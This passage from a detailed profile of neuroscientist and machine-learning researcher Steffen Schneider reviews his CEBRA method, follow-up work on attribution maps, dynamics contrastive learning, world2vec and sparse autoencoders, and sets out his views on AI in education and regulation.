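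Researchers can also use the loss to test hypotheses. An encoder that finds no relation between neural activity and labels has a loss of about $\log n$ for $n$ negative samples, or 6.24 for the 512 used with the rats. Labels that fit the activity give a lower loss, so researchers can compare, for example, how well position and running direction fit it.

CEBRA has two guarantees, and the conditions for the first are much easier to meet. The first is that two models trained to the optimum on the same sufficiently varied data agree up to a linear transformation. This makes the result repeatable, but both models could still misrepresent the latent variables. The second guarantee, that a model recovers the true latent variables, requires assumptions like those of the 2021 theorem, including an even spread of latent variables and a similarity measure that fits how they change. With CEBRA-Behaviour,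 the user chooses the pairs and can make them fit these assumptions, but the variable the model then recovers is the behavioural one the user supplied.

### Rats on a track and mice at the cinema

The rat data came from an earlier study of the hippocampus, a region with neurons that fire when the animal is in particular places. Four rats ran back and forth on a 1.6-metre track for water, while probes recorded between 48 and 120 neurons in each. Trained with position as the label, CEBRA arranged the activity in a loop, with one side for each running direction. CEBRA-Time produced a similar loop without any labels. Training with randomly shuffled labels produced no structure.

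Schneider and colleagues then estimated the rat's position from the most similar points in the embedding. With position and direction as labels, the median error was 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm for shuffled labels. Ding Zhou and Xue-Xin Wei had reported 12 cm with pi-VAE, an earlier method that also uses behavioural labels. Part of that difference could come from CEBRA's use of several time windows at once, so Schneider and colleagues built a version of pi-VAE that does the same. CEBRA still had a significantly lower error, and its embeddings agreed better from rat to rat. (The preprint, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), describes the embedding behind the 5.8 cm as 32-dimensional and the journal article describes it as three-dimensional, with identical results.)

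For the visual cortex, the researchers used recordings from the Allen Institute of mice that watched the same black-and-white film clip ten times. One group of mice had Neuropixels probes, which register electrical pulses directly. In another group, a microscope tracked calcium, which rises more slowly when a neuron fires. The mice had no task, so the researchers used the film as the "behaviour". They used DINO, a vision network, to convert each frame into a list of numbers, and treated moments with similar frames as positive pairs.

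Embeddings from the two kinds of recording became more alike as the number of neurons grew, and more so when the researchers trained on both together. This matters to laboratories that want to compare results across techniques. After joint training, embeddings from within the primary visual cortex still agreed better with each other than with those from other visual areas, so differences between brain regions remained.

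The best-known result comes from decoding the film. The researchers pooled neurons from several mice, trained on nine showings and tested on the tenth. They identified the current frame with more than 95% accuracy, counting a guess as correct if it was within one second (30 frames) of the true frame. The decoder selected from frames of the same film used in training. The experiment shows that the cortex's response to each part of the clip is highly repeatable, but it did not test whether CEBRA can reconstruct a scene that the mouse sees for the first time.

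Other groups have since applied the method to people. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* used CEBRA-Time to turn each whole-brain fMRI scan into a point and follow a participant's brain state over time.

### Criticism of behavioural labels

Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, objected that behavioural labels can create similarities between animals or trials that the neural activity alone does not contain. Their method, published in *Nature Methods* as *MARBLE* (2025), records how activity moves on from each neural state and its neighbours, and uses contrastive learning to represent these local patterns. The user has to say which trials belong to the same experimental condition, but the training does not pull those trials together.

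Gosztolai and colleagues compared the methods on recordings from a monkey that moved a handle towards seven targets. CEBRA-Behaviour, given the target as its label, arranged the targets in the right circle but bunched together all moments of a reach, losing their order in time. MARBLE preserved both the circle and the order, and decoded the hand's velocity more accurately.

The choice of label causes the bunching. If the label is only the target, the start and end of a reach form a positive pair, and an encoder can lower the loss by ignoring time. In a different monkey experiment, Schneider and colleagues had used the hand's continuous position as the label and recovered its path with an $R^2$ of 88%, compared with 82% for their improved pi-VAE and 74% for a linear regression on all neurons.

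In the comparison on rats, which is harder to dismiss, MARBLE used no behavioural data but gave clearer embeddings and better decoding than CEBRA-Time, and its embeddings agreed better across animals. CEBRA-Behaviour had the highest agreement of all, as expected if shared labels help to align the animals. Gosztolai and colleagues were testing their own method and used default settings for CEBRA's decoding, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that CEBRA's agreement between animals depends considerably on labels. This is not a problem for decoding, but the label-free version is the fairer test of whether two brains organise a task in the same way.

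### Which neurons carry what

An embedding can show that a group of neurons encodes position without showing which neurons do. An attribution map is a table that shows which ones do, with a row for each neuron and a column for each latent variable. Researchers usually make one by measuring how much the encoder's output changes when a neuron's activity changes. In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) developed xCEBRA, an alternative with an identifiability guarantee.

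A small example shows why the usual way can mislead. Suppose neuron 1 responds to position plus speed, and neuron 2 to speed alone. To recover position, the encoder has to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1. Its output for position therefore changes with both neurons, although neuron 2 carries no information about position. The matrix of these changes is the encoder's Jacobian, $J_f$, and its inverse gives the correct answer:

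$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_f^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the inverse, rows stand for neurons and columns for position and speed. The zero at the bottom left means position has no effect on neuron 2. Schneider and colleagues call this step the Inverted Neuron Gradient.

Real recordings have many more neurons than latent variables, so many encoders fit equally well. If two neurons both equal the position, an encoder can use the first, the second or their average. The researchers therefore add a penalty to the contrastive loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $J_f$. This sum is $1^2 = 1$ for an encoder that uses one neuron and $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for one that averages both, so training favours the average. The generalised inverse of $(0.5, 0.5)$ is a column with two ones, which correctly shows that both neurons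 depend on the position.

The guarantee requires contrastive learning to have recovered the latent variables up to a linear transformation. That transformation must not mix the groups of variables to be distinguished, such as position and speed, because mixing them would remove the zeros. To keep the groups separate, each needs its own information about which moments are related. The result also assumes a perfectly trained encoder and unlimited data, while real recordings are short and noisy.

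On synthetic data with a known map, xCEBRA distinguished real connections from absent ones better than established methods, including some that remove one input at a time. Nobody knows the true map in a real brain, but a researcher could test xCEBRA's map by silencing the neurons it identifies and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### The thesis

A workshop version of this work, *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, became the last research chapter of the thesis Schneider presented at EPFL on 17 January 2024. The jury included Aapo Hyvärinen, whose research on contrastive learning and identifiability had first interested Schneider in the field.

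Schneider presents the chapters as stages of a scientific study. The robustness papers deal with processing raw data, such as videos of animals, under changing conditions. The 2021 theorem and CEBRA deal with the analysis, in which researchers look for hidden causes. Attribution maps can then help researchers choose what to manipulate in the next experiment. He argues that reproducibility and robustness matter even more in science than in engineering. The study of horses fits this scheme best, because locating body parts is a routine step in research on behaviour. The three papers on test-time adaptation fit less well, because they used no neural or behavioural recordings.

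Mathis wrote in December 2023 that CEBRA had received 70 citations in the seven months since its publication, and that the software had 12,000 downloads. She also quoted an examiner who thought the thesis should be required reading for anyone working between neuroscience and machine learning.

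## The Helmholtz Munich group and his public views on AI, 2024 to 2026

Schneider began looking for a job in the winter of 2022/23, a year before he presented his thesis. He told ELLIS that he wanted to use machine learning in neuroscience and the life sciences, and that he chose academia when many companies turned to scaling up text and vision models. He returned to Helmholtz Munich in March 2024 as a tenure-track group leader. His Dynamical Inference Lab belongs to the Institute of Computational Biology, part of the centre's Computational Health Center.

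Helmholtz Munich's *Dynamical Inference* lists two doctoral candidates in the lab, Rodrigo González Laiz and Tobias Schmidt, and a research engineer, Paul Pommer, along with interns and visitors. Schneider is also an associate of the Munich Center for Machine Learning and, according to GSN-LMU's *Dr. Steffen Schneider*, associate faculty at LMU Munich's neuroscience graduate school. He still gave Helmholtz Munich as his affiliation on the group's October 2026 paper.

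### Dynamics contrastive learning

The group's first paper dealt with a weakness of CEBRA-Time, which gives neighbouring moments similar representations. This suits a system that mostly drifts at random. But if the system is a wheel that turns 5 degrees at every time step, training rewards the encoder for putting consecutive moments in the same place, even though they are always 5 degrees apart.

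González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, added a dynamics model, a function $\hat f$ that moves the representation one step forward before the comparison. They called the method dynamics contrastive learning. The score for a reference observation $y_t$ and a candidate $y'$ is

$$\psi(y_t, y') = -\lVert \hat f(h(y_t)) - h(y') \rVert^2$$

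where $h$ is the encoder. The contrastive loss trains the encoder and the dynamics model together. (The theory also needs a correction for states that the system visits unevenly, but the researchers found that they could usually leave it out.)

Engineers call this kind of task system identification: inferring the rule by which a system changes from observations of it. The theorem assumes latent variables that follow $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_t$, and observations $y_t = g(x_t)$. The rule $f$ must be reversible, and different states must never give the same observation. With unlimited data and perfect training, the method then recovers both the latent variables and the rule, up to a linear transformation $L$ and a shift $b$:

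$$h(g(x)) = Lx + b, \qquad \hat f(z) = L f\big(L^{-1}(z-b)\big) + b$$

For example, suppose a quantity $x$ halves at every step and the encoder returns $z = 2x + 3$. When $x$ falls from 4 to 2, $z$ falls from 11 to 7. The recovered rule is $\hat f(z) = 0.5z + 1.5$, which turns 11 into 7. The values of $z$ differ from those of $x$, but $z$ still moves half the distance to its resting value at each step, as $x$ does. The method can't recover a rule like this one without a dynamics model.

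González Laiz and Schmidt tested the theorem on a million time steps of a simulated system with three latent variables, which rotated by 5 degrees in each plane per step. A random network mixed the variables into 50 observed quantities. With a linear dynamics model, the method recovered the latent variables with an $R^2$ of 99.0%, compared with 73.6% without one and 99.5% when the researchers supplied the true rotation. The error in the rotation matrix was 0.008 with the dynamics model and 0.212 without it.

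The evidence on nonlinear systems is weaker. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, the researchers approximated the rule governing the dynamics by switching between up to 200 linear ones. This recovered the latent variables with an $R^2$ of 94.1%, compared with 41.0% without a dynamics model. However, they acknowledge that the learned rule did not predict meaningfully better than assuming no change. The experiment therefore supports the recovery of latent variables in a nonlinear system, but not the recovery of the rule itself, which the paper's title implies.

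When random noise was larger than the regular motion, the version without a dynamics model did better on the Lorenz data (99.7%) than the switching model (94.1%). This may explain why CEBRA-Time worked on real recordings. González Laiz and colleagues also apply their theorem to wav2vec, since its predictions of future sound act as a simple dynamics model. The theorem fits wav2vec less closely than they suggest, because it uses squared distances, while wav2vec compares vectors by dot product.

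Neuroscientists who want a full statistical model still object to contrastive methods. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) criticises CEBRA and related methods for lacking an explicit model of how hidden states change over time and for giving no probability distribution over those states. Dynamics contrastive learning adds a model of the dynamics, but it still returns a single estimate for each moment with no measure of uncertainty.

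Most of these tests used simulated data, partly because few real recordings come with known dynamics. Schneider leads TIMELY, a project meant to supply better test data, including recordings of the cortex, brain organoids and mouse behaviour. It started in January 2026 with up to €150,000 from the Helmholtz Association, according to Helmholtz Munich.

A related method learns from pairs of observations separated by an unknown change, such as a drug or a rotation. In *Equivariance by Contrast*, Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025) proved that an encoder can learn to represent each change as a matrix if it is trained on enough pairs that share that change. So far they have tested this only on synthetic data and pictures of simple shapes.

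### Steering a system

Because biologists also intervene in the systems they study, the group's newest paper, *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), adds actions to the dynamics model. A network that predicts how its surroundings respond to actions is called a world model.

The dynamics model in world2vec takes the current representation and an action, and returns a velocity. Adding the velocity times the time step to the current representation gives the next one. The researchers trained the model on its own predictions over 10, 20 or 40 steps because small errors compound. A model that overshoots by 1% per step is off by 49% after 40 steps. To control the system, a planner receives pictures of the goal, such as a pendulum standing upright. It simulates many sequences of actions with the model, carries out the beginning of the one that comes closest to the goal, and plans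 again.

The table shows results on three simulated tasks in which the programs receive only images as input. The maximum reward is 1,000. The third column shows how well the predicted representation matches the one the encoder computes a second later.

| Method | Parameters | Match after 1 second ($R^2$) | Pendulum | Reaching arm | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
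| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive version | 0.3 million | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art control holds only for the reaching arm. World2vec came second on the pendulum and failed to balance the pole. The comparison is also uneven because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned by trial and error with rewards, while world2vec had only 200,000 images of random movements and the goal images.

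Its predictions were clearly better, though the third column exaggerates the lead because each model's predictions are compared with the output of its own encoder, which is easy to predict if the encoder discards most information. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also tested whether a prediction could pick out the true future among 512 alternatives. World2vec succeeded 70.7% of the time and DreamerV3 52.7%.

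### Sparse autoencoders

The group's other main line of work examines what happens inside large vision models. Hyesu Lim of KAIST in South Korea led the first study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), while visiting Helmholtz Munich. The paper looks at what changes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when researchers adapt it to a new task.

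CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into 14 × 14 patches and represents each as 768 numbers, alongside one summary vector for the whole picture. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the 768 numbers as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, here 49,152. For a patch vector $z$, it computes feature strengths $a = \phi(W_E^\top z)$, where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $W_D^\top a$. Training minimises

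$$\lVert W_D^\top a - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. To find out what each feature stood for, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most. One feature responded to dogs' noses and another to the printed word "MILK". Since every patch has its own feature strengths, the researchers could also mark where in a picture a feature was active.

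They then compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe. MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra input vectors on a small number of labelled examples, so they could use the same sparse autoencoder for both versions. For each class of images, they counted the features that were highly active in both versions and those that became highly active only after adaptation. The table gives averages per class for four of the eleven datasets.

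| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Features active in both | Newly active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.00 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 |

On flower images, accuracy rose by almost 32 points with almost no new features. The adapted model also did better than the original when the researchers kept only the same number of top features active in each. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation mostly connects concepts CLIP already recognises to the right classes. Satellite images, which differ most from ordinary photographs, were the main exception. The conclusion fits Schneider's earlier finding that networks can improve on corrupted images without changes to their trained weights.

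The study does not prove that adaptation in general works this way. MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so it has less room to create new concepts than full retraining, which the researchers did not test. They also trained the sparse autoencoder on the unadapted model, so a concept that appeared only after adaptation might have no feature of its own. The features also miss some of the information CLIP uses, since replacing CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%.

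A broader criticism of sparse autoencoders is that the concepts they find depend on how researchers set them up. The group's own work on blood cells supports this. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on about 42,000 images of single cells and counted 2,936 features that were active strongly enough to be of interest. Doubling the number of available features raised the count to 3,518, and a tenfold stronger sparsity penalty cut it to 128. More than half of the available features never became active. The count therefore can't be taken as the number of concepts the underlying network uses.

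The case for the method is that it can find useful concepts that no one has labelled. Using the features in each person's cells, a simple classifier distinguished four genetic subtypes of leukaemia and healthy donors about as well as a deep learning system built for the task. An expert then examined the 50 features that pointed most strongly to each of two subtypes, and recognised 32 as specific to the disease for one subtype but only 10 for the other. The remaining features may reflect signs that experts overlook, or quirks of the data.

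Researchers can also apply the features to a dataset to see what a model would learn from it. *ConceptScope* (2025), which Schneider wrote with Choi, Lim and Jaegul Choo, reports that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater, so a classifier may learn to identify the turtles by the sand.

### Work outside the laboratory

In 2019, before his doctorate, Schneider started KI macht Schule ("AI at schools") with other students and recent graduates. They incorporated it as a non-profit two years later. It gives courses for pupils and teachers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, and runs a platform with teaching materials and AI tools. By the end of 2024 it had reached several thousand people, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Steffen Schneider Named Early Career Scientist of the Year 2024*. He received the €5,000 award from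 academics, a German career platform, for both his research and his voluntary work. He is also a member of the Young Academy for a five-year term.

Schneider discloses on his GitHub profile, stes, that he co-founded Kinematik AI in 2023. The company offers the drug and animal health industries customised software for analysing behaviour.

### His views on AI

Schneider mainly hopes AI will help scientists make discoveries. He told ELLIS that the life sciences have more and more data but very few algorithms to make sense of it. He sees promise in a "lab in the loop", in which a model learns from an experiment and then identifies the most worthwhile next experiment. He thinks this is now possible because researchers understand the theory of machine learning much better than they did ten years ago.

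In Helmholtz Munich's *Fit for AI*, an interview last updated in December 2025, Schneider compares his research to a four-year-old learning to ride a bicycle. The child works out how the bicycle responds and uses this to get where she wants to go. Schneider similarly wants to learn how a cell culture or the brain behaves, then steer it towards a desired state. He regards diseases as deviations from a system's normal behaviour, so he wants to model the normal state first. World2vec is a step in this direction, but the simulated pendulum used to test it is far simpler than a cell culture, and the testers know its full state.

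In *Education in the Age of AI*, an undated set of slides on the US National Academies website, Schneider worries that pupils will use AI to get from a task to its solution without practising skills such as researching, evaluating, writing and calculating. He calls this "skill skipping". He argues that AI is changing every subject and that schools should respond with more project work, critical thinking and tutoring software that adapts to each pupil, rather than keep AI out.

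He also told Helmholtz Munich that generative AI moves people into a delegating role, which they have to learn. The two points are in some tension, because a pupil who delegates an essay or a calculation has to judge the result, which takes some of the skills that delegating lets pupils skip. The slides contain no data on how often this happens or whether project work prevents it.

Schneider proposes spreading good teaching materials through open platforms where teachers, researchers and companies develop them together. He points to AIS, a €60 million German project to build a public platform for adaptive learning. KI macht Schule, which runs its own platform, recommended the same approach to Germany's education ministers in 2024, so he is also an advocate for it.

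Schneider told Helmholtz Munich that decisions about regulating AI belong to the public "through democratic processes", not to scientists. He considers this a reason to teach people about AI early. In 2018, he and other scholarship holders questioned passers-by in Cologne and found that most knew very little about AI, although researchers had been discussing it intensively for years. He wants Europe to consider which uses of AI to encourage and which to regulate, but he does not say how he would divide them. Neither the two interviews nor the slides address catastrophic risks from AI or the alignment of advanced systems.
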